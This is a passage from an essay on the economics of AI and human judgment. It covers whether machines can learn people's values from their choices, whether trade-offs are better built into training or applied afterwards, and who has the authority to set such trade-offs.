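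Privacy is another of the limits from 2018. If people refuse to give machines information, human judgment is still needed. A model can learn from general text what a typical patient wants, but not what a particular one wants. Suppose the typical cost ratio is 4, so the model recommends treatment above a risk of 20%. A patient whose own ratio is 1 would want treatment only above 50%, so the model would wrongly recommend it to that patient at risks between 20% and 50%. A doctor who knows the patient's preferences can do better, but the doctor learned them from the patient, who could also tell a machine. Privacy therefore protects human judgment only where people confide more in other people than in machines, or where the law stops companies from keeping what people tell them.

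The last limit is that training machines depends on workers' cooperation. Agrawal and colleagues point out that workers have an incentive to sabotage the training if its purpose is to replace them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this resistance will fail. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever work people can.) They describe a "Codifier's Curse" in which experts create data for automating similar cases later every time they correct an AI's output or resolve an unusual case. In their model, this adds β × T to the stock of knowledge that machines can use, where T is the time experts spend on work that nobody can yet measure and β is the rate at which digital systems capture it.

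Experts could refuse to take part, but Catalini and colleagues compare their situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Experts as a group would gain by withholding what they know, but each does better by selling it, because few have unique experience and a competitor will take the money if they don't. *The Capability Transfer* considers a similar objection, that a firm's ten senior experts are "a rounding error" next to the text its AI vendor has already collected. But it adds that where vendors still need human examples, they have to hire practising experts to supply them.

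This seems right for general skills such as reading scans or drafting contracts. Refusal is more effective when the knowledge is local, such as which of a firm's suppliers will deliver in a crisis, because no outside contractor can provide it. The capture rate will also be low for judgment that people exercise in conversation or in deciding not to act. Otherwise, workers can hardly sabotage the training without doing their jobs badly, because their work produces the training examples.

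### What happens to the complement claim

In the 2018 model with many states, people must judge the m − k states that machines don't handle. That number falls when people write their judgment into software, which raises k. If machines learn judgment from examples, k can rise without anyone having to write it down.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely states, and better prediction raises m from 40 to 60. If k rises from 20 to 30, the human domain grows from 20 states to 30, and a small improvement in human judgment becomes 50% more valuable. If k instead rises to 55, the human domain shrinks to 5 states, and the same improvement in judgment loses three quarters of its original value.

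Machines may also work out the payoffs in the remaining states as those states arise, as people do. The table shows the gain over the default, averaged across all 100 states, for the case with 30 states left. It uses the values from the surgery example: 8 for knowing the right action, 6 for the default, and 0.9 for the quality of human judgment (λ̂).

| Quality of the machine's judgment | Gain from the best available judgment | Part that only a person can add |
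|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.48 | 0 |

As in the single surgery decision, people add nothing when the machine has a quality of 0.95. Judgment still complements prediction, because the gain from judgment would rise from 0.48 to 0.64 if the AI learned to recognise ten more states. The claim that cheap prediction makes judgment more valuable can therefore be true even if the value of human judgment falls to zero.

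People may lose the work before machines match them. In the second row, a person improves each of the 30 decisions by 0.8. An employer who cares only about the payoff will still use the machine if a person costs over 0.8 more per decision than the machine does.

### Judgment that can be copied

Machines also have an advantage in scale. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, a 2024 model of work and firms, the same algorithm can run on every computer in the economy, whereas a person can apply their knowledge only in the time they have.

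For example, suppose a doctor earning $200 an hour spends three minutes weighing up each case, so the judgment costs $10 per patient. A panel of experts paid the same rate could spend 1,000 hours working out the cost ratio for $200,000, which is two cents per patient if hospitals apply the ratio to 10 million patients. The panel can think far more carefully than any single doctor, but it needs far fewer people, and any mistake it makes affects all 10 million patients.

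Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask how this affects decision rights. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because so much knowledge is local and hard to communicate. In their model, a café chain should leave control with its local managers as long as only the managers can know what the neighbourhood likes. Managers who own their cafés have more reason to learn this, because the knowledge keeps its value even if they fall out with headquarters.

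If AI can record that knowledge and pass it on, headquarters can use it to coordinate the cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central control is then better whenever coordination raises the return to a manager's effort by more than three times the share of that return managers could get without headquarters. If that share is 20%, for example, a gain of more than 60% is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They consider early evidence largely consistent with this, but it comes from older information technology, so it only weakly supports a claim about much more capable AI.

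In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that headquarters often has the knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to market a product or run a supply chain, while local staff follow a manual. AI could give an independent restaurant owner the demand forecasts and customer analysis that once required a large company. This would spread decisions among more people, as long as the AI itself is widely available.

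The two arguments are about different kinds of judgment. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café managers lose control because headquarters can copy what they know about payoffs. Goldfarb's restaurant owner gains because spotting opportunities becomes more important once anyone can carry them out. Copying therefore seems likely to concentrate judgment about payoffs among those who set the rules, but its effect on judgment about opportunities is less clear.

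### Economists who expect machines to supply judgment

Catalini and colleagues dispute the "bicycles for the mind" model, in which people supply the judgment and AI is a tool. They argue that AI agents able to plan, act and learn will "increasingly internalize the very judgment capacities these models reserve for humans". They expect the ability to verify what machines have done, and to take responsibility for it, to become scarce. People would also still settle conflicts between values and act in situations where nobody has a reliable model, although Catalini and colleagues expect such situations to become rarer.

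Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, goes further. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if it must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary if it need not. He proves that machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. He lists decision making among the possible bottlenecks, and judicial work among the possible supplementary tasks that may stay human.

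Restrepo explains why judgment would not be left to people if it is a bottleneck, meaning that growth depends on it. If machines did everything except judgment, their output would grow with computing power while the amount of judgment stayed fixed. Growth would stall, so it would be worthwhile to use some of the computing power for judgment. People therefore could not rely on specialising in judgment when machines are better at it, even though countries gain from trade by specialising.

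People could still earn money from judgment, but the cost of replacing them would cap their wages. If matching an hour of a manager's judgment takes computing power that could otherwise produce $30 of output, no employer will pay the manager more than $30 an hour in the long run. Restrepo also shows that if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources, total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because workers could keep producing among themselves as they did before. But their share of national income would fall towards zero.

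Restrepo assumes that machines will learn judgment, so his results can't be used to show that they will. The results do show that high pay for judgment today would be poor evidence against it. In his model, when a lack of better algorithms holds automation back, workers can earn a premium for the tasks that machines can't yet do, then lose it suddenly when machines learn the last of them. The 2016 argument could therefore hold during the transition but fail once it is over.

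In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) also expects progress towards AGI to diminish the role of labour. In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he says that land was the scarce input for most of history, until the Industrial Revolution made labour scarce instead. If AI makes labour reproducible, a shortage of workers will no longer limit production.

### The reply that new decisions keep appearing

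Automating some tasks can raise the value of those that remain. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which doing any task badly reduces the value of the rest. Suppose a manager splits ten hours equally between scheduling and negotiating, quality rises in proportion to the time spent, and the value of the work is the product of the two qualities. If a machine takes over the scheduling at the same quality, the manager can spend all ten hours negotiating, which doubles the value of the work. In Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the similar example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can take more care over strategy. These gains depend on automation being partial, because once a machine can negotiate too, the manager has no task left to move to.

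The reply therefore holds only if new work that only people can do keeps appearing. As Agrawal and colleagues noted in 2018, Acemoglu and Restrepo once called it a "natural assumption" that only labour could perform newly created tasks. Restrepo dropped that assumption in a 2025 paper. Opportunity judgment is a better reason to expect such work, since somebody has to notice that there is something new to decide. Records of past work contain only the opportunities people noticed, so a machine trained only to copy people will tend to miss the same ones they did. But this doesn't give people a lasting advantage, because they missed those opportunities too and a machine can search many more possibilities.

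Even if new kinds of decision never stop appearing, machines may learn them so quickly that people have few left to make. Suppose ten new kinds appear each year and people handle each kind until machines have learned it. If learning takes three years, people handle 30 kinds at any time. If it takes six months, they handle five. New kinds would then have to appear six times as fast for people to still have 30.

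## The view that machines learn what people choose, not what they value

The argument that machines will learn judgment relies on records of what people do, such as their purchases, clicks and diagnoses. Sceptics accept that machines will predict such behaviour very well, but doubt that this amounts to learning the payoff function u(x, θ), because people often choose things they don't value. Some add that people have no settled values about many trade-offs until they have to decide.

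### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner can't resist crisps, so they have always bought only a few small bags. Because the crisps run out quickly, the pantry orders large bags, and then more of them. It correctly predicts what the owner will eat but leaves them worse off. The manufacturer in this example cares only about the owner's long-term satisfaction, so the harm doesn't come from a wish to sell more food.

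On this account, behaviour results from a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's opinion, mixed with temptation, habit and tiredness. Recovering the mental state means working backwards from the behaviour, which Kleinberg and colleagues call inversion. They compare it to sonar, where a submarine crew times an echo but can turn that time into a distance only if they know how fast sound travels in the water. More echoes wouldn't tell them this. Similarly, more records of what someone eats improve predictions of what they will eat, but don't show which food they were glad to have eaten.

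The problem also affects machines that learn from experts. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. A model trained on their diagnoses also learns from the ones they made when tired. Fatigue could distort a learned cost ratio in the same way. If a doctor's considered treatment threshold is a 20% risk, the ratio is 4, but if the doctor treats at 10% when tired, those cases imply a ratio of 9. A model trained on all the records will learn a ratio between 4 and 9 and apply it at all hours.

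### Why choices alone cannot settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even a machine that knew what a person would do in every situation could not infer the person's values from that behaviour alone. The machine would have to split the behaviour into a reward function (what the person values) and a planner (how the person turns values into actions, including any mistakes), and any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

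Suppose a person eats crisps every evening that there are crisps in the house. At least four explanations fit.

| What the person values | How the person decides | Best advice |
|---|---|---|
| Snacking, by 2 | Takes the better option | Keep crisps in the house |
| Not snacking, by 3 | Gives in to whatever is in sight | Keep crisps out |
| Neither | Snacks out of habit | Either will do |
| Not snacking, by 2 | Always takes the worse option | Keep crisps out |

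If we consider only the first two explanations, let q be the probability that the person is failing to resist. Buying crisps gains 2 if the person likes snacking and loses 3 if they can't resist. An assistant should therefore buy them only if 2(1 − q) is more than 3q, or when q is below 40%. Both explanations predict a snack every evening, so a thousand evenings of records don't change q. An assistant that starts with q at 30% will keep buying crisps, and one that starts with q at 50% will never buy them.

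When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that this rule doesn't pick out the sensible one. "The person values nothing and just does these things" is about as short as a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies. The explanation in the fourth row of the table is also barely longer than the one in the first, since it only reverses both the values and the way of deciding. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are longer is a plausible conjecture.

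Watching the person in other situations is of limited help. If they ask a partner to hide the crisps, most people would conclude that they are struggling to resist, but they may enjoy crisps and have made the request by mistake, out of needless worry about their weight. To decide which act is the mistake, the machine needs a further assumption, such as that people choose better when they are calm. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". The choice formula behind most preference models assumes that people usually choose the better option, so someone who snacks on most evenings would count as valuing snacks.

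Economists face a milder version of the problem even when they assume people are rational. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that always fits behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for an action to the logarithm of how often people take it. This differs from the true reward because it mixes what people enjoy now with what they expect later. Experiments that change people's circumstances can sometimes separate the two, and some predictions hold whichever reward is correct.

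Armstrong and Mindermann's result is sound, but it is little evidence that people judge better than machines, because it applies to human observers too. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Developers can build such assumptions into a machine. A language model may also learn them from text, where people often write that they regret what they ate, if its developers assume that people usually mean what they write. Either way, a person has to supply an assumption but doesn't have to judge each case.

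### Biases and hidden flaws

More recent papers find that ordinary mistakes cause similar problems. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users who learn from experience which option is best. Suppose a café serves a good meal 60% of the time, but one customer fails to notice half of the good meals. That customer behaves exactly like an unbiased customer of a café that serves a good meal 30% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the customers' choices can tell the two apart better than guessing.

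An observer who can intervene may do better. Someone with confirmation bias ignores evidence against what they already believe, so the observer can make their favourite option fail repeatedly and see whether they give it up. In simulations, this test identified most biased users within 16 to 27 rounds. The test doesn't work on the café customer, whose bias doesn't depend on what they believe. Biechy and colleagues also consider even 16 failures in a row too disruptive for real users, and say that nobody should fabricate outcomes.

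The ratings used to train language models have a related weakness. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that raters may split almost evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good, or because one has a flaw that is hard to spot. Xing's model multiplies the difference in value between the answers by the raters' attention, so a difference of 2 at a tenth of full attention produces the same 55% vote as a difference of 0.2 at full attention. Collecting more votes doesn't distinguish the two cases.

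Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. About 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because the difference is easy to see. Although A wins both of its comparisons, the standard method ranks B first because B beats C by such a wide margin.

Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. About 4.2% of the variation in the votes could not be explained by any single score per model, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, and might instead come from pooling voters who want different things. Scores learned from ratings therefore seem to summarise these votes fairly well, but they are less trustworthy where the most important flaws are the hardest to see.

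### Trade-offs that do not exist yet

These arguments assume that people already have values that a machine could get wrong. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic reviews evidence that people often work out their preferences only when they have to express them, especially in complex or unfamiliar decisions. How they are asked then affects their answer.

Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this on visitors to a Las Vegas casino. The safer of two bets gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and about half the participants chose each. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. A machine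 trained on the choices would estimate that people value the bets about equally, while one trained on the prices would estimate that they value the long shot more.

The same thing happens with trade-offs between money and lives. Slovic describes a study of two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When people chose between them, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other participants filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally good, and their figures implied that only 4% would pick that programme. Slovic argues that when people choose, they favour whatever matters most because that is easy to justify, whereas filling in a figure makes them think about amounts. A government that wanted to know how much to spend per life saved would get very different answers from these two reasonable questions.

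A machine could learn to predict both answers, but it couldn't learn which one should count. This seems to me the most durable of the sceptical arguments, because better prediction doesn't resolve it.

However, economists who tried to eliminate these reversals eventually succeeded in markets where people decided repeatedly, got feedback and found inconsistency expensive. The argument is therefore weaker for buying groceries than for rare and serious decisions, such as those of patients whose wishes change during an illness. Simon (2008) also found that the shifts in people's preferences during a decision fade within a week, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. This suggests a more stable baseline that a machine could estimate, though the baseline may not settle a trade-off the person has never faced.

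Human advisers have this problem too, because a doctor who asks what a patient wants also shapes the answer. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who ask about values should act as "architects" rather than "archaeologists", helping others build a preference they can defend. A machine might do this well, but it would then help create the preferences it was supposed to predict, possibly for millions of people at once.

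### Reasons and norms

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even a stable preference leaves out the reason for it. Suppose two managers reject the cheapest supplier, one because it delivers late and the other because it mistreats its staff. Their choices give a preference model identical data. If the supplier starts delivering on time, only the first manager will sign a contract.

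Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three steps. People evaluate the options by separate standards, such as honesty or helpfulness, then weigh those standards against each other where they can, and then decide. When they can't weigh the standards, they may find neither option better without finding them equally good, as when someone chooses between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom. A small pay rise in one country may well not settle that choice, as it would if the options were equally good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that a rational person forced to make such choices can look irrational to a machine that ranks every option on one scale.

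Norms are also hard to express as rewards. A reward that depends only on the present situation can't capture the wish to keep a promise unless the description of that situation includes the promise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role and agreed by the people affected, instead of maximising anyone's preferences.

These objections apply more strongly to preference models than to machines in general. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest that language models can learn from human writing roughly what words like "helpful" mean. A language model can also ask the managers why they rejected the supplier.

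### How far better data would help

Kleinberg and colleagues recommend comparing quick actions, such as clicking on an article, with more deliberate ones, such as reading it to the end. A company can also go beyond behaviour by surveying a small sample of users and applying the results to similar people. It might learn that 50-year-old pantry owners regret eating more than a handful of crisps a week, while teenage athletes regret it much less.

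Delayed ratings can settle the snacking example quickly. Suppose people who can't resist crisps say the next day that they regret them 80% of the time, and people who like snacking say so 20% of the time. If the assistant starts with q at 30%, a single report of regret raises it to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%.

That is above the 40% limit, so the assistant should stop buying crisps. If regret is a good guide to what the person values, the assistant has learned from one answer what it could not learn from a thousand evenings of watching.

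People's statements about themselves can be wrong, though. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as their most important reason for wanting an AI's help, but urgency had almost no relation to their choices. The effort a task required predicted their choices best, with a correlation of about 0.6. The study treats choices as the truth, which the sceptics dispute, but it shows that asking people what they value won't always correct a misleading record of their choices. Surveys may also reveal what people value without revealing how much. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how users weigh their values against one another, and that weighing is what judgment has to supply.

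Some researchers try to infer motives directly. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that connects observations of someone's computer use, such as overdue homework and a growing list of commitments, to explain why they act as they do. Twelve people let it observe their computer use for at least four days. The actions it proposed met their underlying needs significantly better than the alternatives did, and were just as useful immediately. This is encouraging, but the trial was small, and people may give high ratings to any flattering account of their motives. The result would be more convincing if participants were still glad of the help months later.

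Users can also correct a machine by changing their behaviour, though this takes effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models people whose impulses keep them engaged with things they don't value. Suppose tempting videos hold a user for 30 minutes and useful ones for 10. An algorithm that maximises viewing time will switch to useful videos only if the user opens the tempting ones less than a third of the time. This may be hardest for the people who most need the correction.

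A machine that sometimes misreads people can still be worth using, because human advisers misread them too. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians are more likely to miss physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. A machine trained on the clinicians' judgments would repeat the error, while one trained on what patients say about their pain might avoid it. But a machine doesn't always take the place of a human adviser. The pantry's owner, for example, was doing well alone with a few small bags before the pantry took over.

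### Evidence that would decide between the views

Researchers could train one assistant only on people's choices and another on the same choices plus ratings collected a month later. New users would then get advice from both assistants and from a human adviser who knows them. Later, the users would say how glad they were of the advice.

If the first assistant's advice becomes as welcome as the human's once it has enough data, the inversion problem matters little in practice. If it gets better at predicting choices but its advice doesn't improve, the sceptics are right about learning from choices. The second assistant might still succeed, which would support the view that machines will learn judgment, but from different data. Human judgment would keep its value on these grounds only if the human adviser beat both assistants. Experiments comparing what social media users engage with and what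 they say they want test part of this, but they don't include a human adviser.

Studying constructed preferences requires a different experiment. Researchers would put the same unfamiliar trade-off to people in several ways, then show them where their answers conflict. If people settle on one answer and keep to it, a machine could learn to predict that answer. If they don't, better data won't help, and someone will have to decide which way of asking should count.

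Both experiments rest on the assumption that what people say on reflection is closer to their values than what they first chose. Few would object to this assumption when the choice is about crisps, but it is more doubtful for someone who has got used to a bad job and now rates it highly.

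## The view that people should set the trade-offs even if machines can guess them

Even if machines overcame these problems and estimated what people value as well as any human adviser could, two arguments for leaving the trade-offs to people would still apply. The design argument is that a model predicts better if its developers leave the trade-offs out of its training and someone applies them afterwards. The authority argument is that some trade-offs burden other people, so whoever sets them must have the right to do so and must answer for the result.

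### Training on weighted errors

Missing a case of pneumonia is far worse than wrongly suspecting one. Developers often embed this in a diagnostic model by penalising missed cases more heavily during training. The alternative is separation, where they train the model only to predict and weight the two kinds of error afterwards, when using its predictions. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Misaligned by Design* and found that separation worked better, although one might expect embedding to help the model concentrate on the errors that matter.

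A model learns by reducing its loss, a penalty for poor predictions. The standard loss for each case is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The class-weighted loss is −w log p, where w is larger for the class that matters most. Autor and colleagues gave one class at a time 99 times the weight of any other. They trained some models on the weighted loss and others on the standard loss, then used the same weights to adjust the second group's predictions. They judged both groups by the weighted loss on new images. The table shows averages over five training runs.

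| Class with the extra weight | Loss with weights in training | Loss with weights applied afterwards | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (chest X-rays) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung (chest X-rays) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Enlarged heart (chest X-rays) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (chest X-rays) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats (photos of ten kinds of object) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
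| Maple trees (photos of 100 kinds) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

The models trained without weights did better at the weighted goal every time. Their worst run beat the best run of the models trained with weights, except for infiltration.

The final classifications improved less. A score that weights correct answers by their importance rose by 5.8% for pneumonia and 2.3% for collapsed lungs, but didn't change for enlarged hearts or infiltration. We should expect this, since a more accurate probability changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold. Models that never used the weights, in training or afterwards, had a higher weighted loss than models trained with them, so the weights have to be used at some stage.

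### Why the weights can blunt learning

If the true probability of pneumonia is q and missed cases have weight w, a model minimises its weighted loss by reporting

wq / (wq + 1 − q).

With a weight of 99, the reports look like this:

| True probability | Reported probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

Acting when the report reaches 50% is the same as acting when the true probability reaches 1%, which is the right threshold for a cost ratio of 99. If the model had already learned everything it could, embedding would do no harm, because anyone who knew the formula could turn the reports back into true probabilities.

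The harm arises because the weighted loss rewards the model less for learning some distinctions. Suppose half of a group of patients have a 50% chance of pneumonia and half have a 90% chance, but the model can't tell them apart and treats them all as 70%. Learning the difference would cut its standard loss by 17%, but its weighted loss by only 7%, because the probability it reports under the weighted loss is close to 100% for both groups. Multiplying both weights by a constant wouldn't help, since engineers would offset it by adjusting how fast the model learns.

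Near the threshold, the effect reverses. If half the patients have a risk of 0.1% and half have 1.9%, learning the difference cuts the standard loss by 9% and the weighted loss by 21%. A hospital with a 1% threshold needs to tell these two groups apart, so in theory embedding might have helped. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and that it could work where early learning is very easy.

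The case against embedding therefore rests more on the experiments than on the theory, and the experiments cover two kinds of image task, mostly with one extreme cost ratio. Autor and colleagues also suspect that the harm grows with the task's complexity, because they found clear losses with many classes while earlier work with two classes did not. A bank that only sorts payments into fraudulent and genuine may lose little by embedding its cost ratio.

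### When separation is better for every user

Gans generalises the result from one cost ratio to any decision that depends on the same two-outcome prediction. In his model, training is a choice of how far to spread the predicted probabilities. Giving every payment the average risk of fraud is accurate but useless, and an accurate model becomes more informative as its predictions spread further from the average. Spreading them takes data and computing power, and developers penalise extreme outputs to stop a model from memorising its training examples. If embedding makes spreading the predictions less worthwhile but no easier, they bunch around the average.

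Suppose a bank has 200 payments, and a missed fraud costs four times as much as a false alarm, so the bank should refuse any payment with more than a 20% chance of fraud. A model trained only to predict gives half of the payments a 5% chance of fraud and the other half 25%. The bank refuses the payments rated 25%, which means 75 false alarms and five missed frauds. If each false alarm counts as 1, the loss is 75 + 5 × 4 = 95.

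A model with the cost ratio embedded in its training learns less and gives half of the payments a fraud risk of 12% and the other half 18%. Both figures are below the threshold, so the bank approves everything and misses all 30 frauds, for a loss of 120. Lowering the threshold to 15% would raise the loss to 130. The bank would then refuse the whole 18% group, which contains about 65 risky payments and 35 safe ones, causing 82 false alarms and still missing 12 frauds. No threshold can separate the risky payments from the safe ones within a group, because the model gives them all the same figure.

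Separation also helps when priorities change. If the bank decides that a missed fraud is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%. With the first model, the bank still refuses only the risky half and its loss is 120, but with the second it refuses everything and its loss is 170.

The proof requires that embedding reduce the reward for informative predictions, and reduce it most for the most informative ones. A class-weighted loss meets this condition if neither weight is above 1, but may not otherwise. Weights of 99 and 1 express the same preferences as weights of 1 and 1/99, so whether the condition holds depends partly on the choice of scale, which doesn't reflect anyone's values.

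Gans also assumes that one of the two models is more informative overall. This could be false in the pneumonia example, since weighting might make a model more informative about risks near 1% and less informative about higher ones. A hospital with a 1% threshold might then prefer the weighted model, while one with a 50% threshold would prefer the other. Developers can check the assumption by comparing how widely the two models' predictions spread after correcting both to match observed frequencies.

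Even where the theorem applies, it only covers when the trade-offs enter, so it doesn't settle who chooses them. A preference model could estimate the bank's cost ratio and apply it after the prediction. Separation still makes human control easier, because people can read the trade-off as a number and change it without retraining anything. Gans suggests handling fairness rules this way because they differ between places and change over time.

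### When people apply the trade-offs badly

Separation works only if someone applies the right threshold to the probabilities. Gans cites research in which radiologists overrode accurate AI predictions with worse judgments. He therefore also accounts for the attention a person needs, which rises with the amount of information they have to process. Embedding is better when the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses.

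Suppose a tool trained only to predict improves each decision by 10 and takes five units of attention to use, while a tool with embedded trade-offs improves it by 8 and takes two. If a unit of attention is worth 0.5, the first tool has a net benefit of 7.5 and the second 7. If it is worth 1, the net benefits are 5 and 6, so the second tool is better. If it is worth 3, nobody would use the first tool, while the second would still have a net benefit of 2.

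This reversal depends on people having to use the tool's output in the form it is given. As Gans points out, a designer could train the model only to predict and then show users a simple recommendation or a few risk bands. That would save most of the attention without losing the information. The reversal is therefore mainly a reason to design better interfaces, though whoever designs a recommendation also has to choose its threshold.

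Building a person's own preferences into a machine does not always help that person. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who has three routes to choose from and mistakes the second-best for the best 10% of the time. A map that ranked the routes by her preferences and showed her the top two would leave her making the same mistake. A map that wrongly ranked the third route above the second would show her the first and third, and she would always choose correctly. This works only because the map's error removes the route she confuses with the best one. An error that hid the best route would make her worse off.

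### Training language models on human feedback

Gans treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as another form of embedding. In his model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score / k) and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The score comes from the reward model, and a smaller k means that training changes the probabilities more.

Suppose a language model is equally likely to give a thorough answer or a short one, and raters score the thorough answer higher by 1. Training raises the probability of a thorough answer to 88% if k is 0.5, and to 98% if k is 0.25. This is better for everyone who agrees with the raters. But if an app generates four answers and picks the one that best suits a user who prefers short ones, its chance of finding a short answer falls from 94% with the original model to about 40% after training with k at 0.5, and 7% with k at 0.25.

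Gans concludes that training on feedback improves results when the goal is stable and the scores measure it well. When goals vary between users or change over time, he recommends keeping the model's range of answers broad and choosing among them later. If that would be too slow or expensive, he says developers should train preferences into the model but do so less aggressively, which also limits the damage from flawed scores. For safety filters, he recommends predicting whether an answer is acceptable and separately setting the threshold for blocking it.

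This part of the paper is more speculative than the theorem. It compares a trained model with an ideal system that knows what each user wants and can find the best answer the original model could give. Users can also ask for a short answer, and training on feedback can make a model better at following such requests. The loss of variety probably matters most for preferences people don't think to mention.

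### Why being right may not be enough

A new training method that removed the drawbacks of embedding would undermine the design argument but not the authority argument, which doesn't depend on how models learn. Suppose a dam operator can protect a town from a flood that may reach it by releasing water early, but doing so would ruin nearby farmland. Even if a machine could accurately estimate how much the region's residents value homes compared with crops, the farmers could still ask what gives the machine, or the company that runs it, the right to flood their fields.

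The philosopher David Estlund made the general point in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on the website Cato Unbound (2006). Caplan thought economists' views should carry more weight because economists know more about policy. Estlund replied, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If knowing best were enough, he argued, Catholics would have a right to rule as long as Catholicism was true. Estlund holds that expertise justifies political power only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise. They might reasonably doubt that claim, because educated people as a group may have biases that nobody has yet identified.

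In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan answers that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us", and suspects that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Being in the majority doesn't make anyone wise, but an equal vote is easier to justify to those who lose because it doesn't require them to accept that others know better than they do.

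The dam operator might lack legitimacy or authority, which Enoch distinguishes in *On Estlund's democratic authority*. Legitimacy makes it permissible for a state to issue and enforce commands because of how it produced them, while authority is the power to create moral duties. The operator needs legitimacy for flooding the fields to be permissible, and authority for the farmers to have a duty not to block the gates.

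Legitimacy can matter more when software enforces the rules. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) observes that people can break a law and risk the penalty, whereas software can make disobedience impossible. Meta's virtual world, for example, needs no rule against groping other users' avatars, because the software stops users from getting close enough. Few people would object to that, but if a system enforces a more controversial trade-off the same way, people can't resist it unless its designers have let them.

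### Could a machine speak for the public?

People could use a preference model only to report what they want, as an opinion poll does, without claiming that it knows best. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) therefore ask in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* why a sufficiently good model shouldn't replace voting. They recall a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov in which a computer interviews a single citizen and then works out who should govern.

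One objection is that people can't give informed consent to a process they don't understand. Nobody can check whether a language model gave every person's opinion equal weight, whereas anyone can see that each vote counts once. Voters can also remove a politician, but a language model has no responsibility for its output and faces no consequences for being wrong. And if people come to think of a machine as superintelligent, nobody will feel qualified to challenge it.

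Some of these objections may weaken if better tools let people trace how a model used their opinions, or if future models give more consistent explanations. The more lasting objection is that the public has no single will for a machine to discover. Suppose 60% of residents slightly prefer to protect the town and 40% strongly prefer to protect the farmland. A majority vote would favour the town, but weighting preferences by strength may favour the farmland. Even a perfect prediction of everyone's preferences wouldn't settle which method the operator should use. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that AI summaries of public opinion can help people understand one another, but shouldn't be binding.

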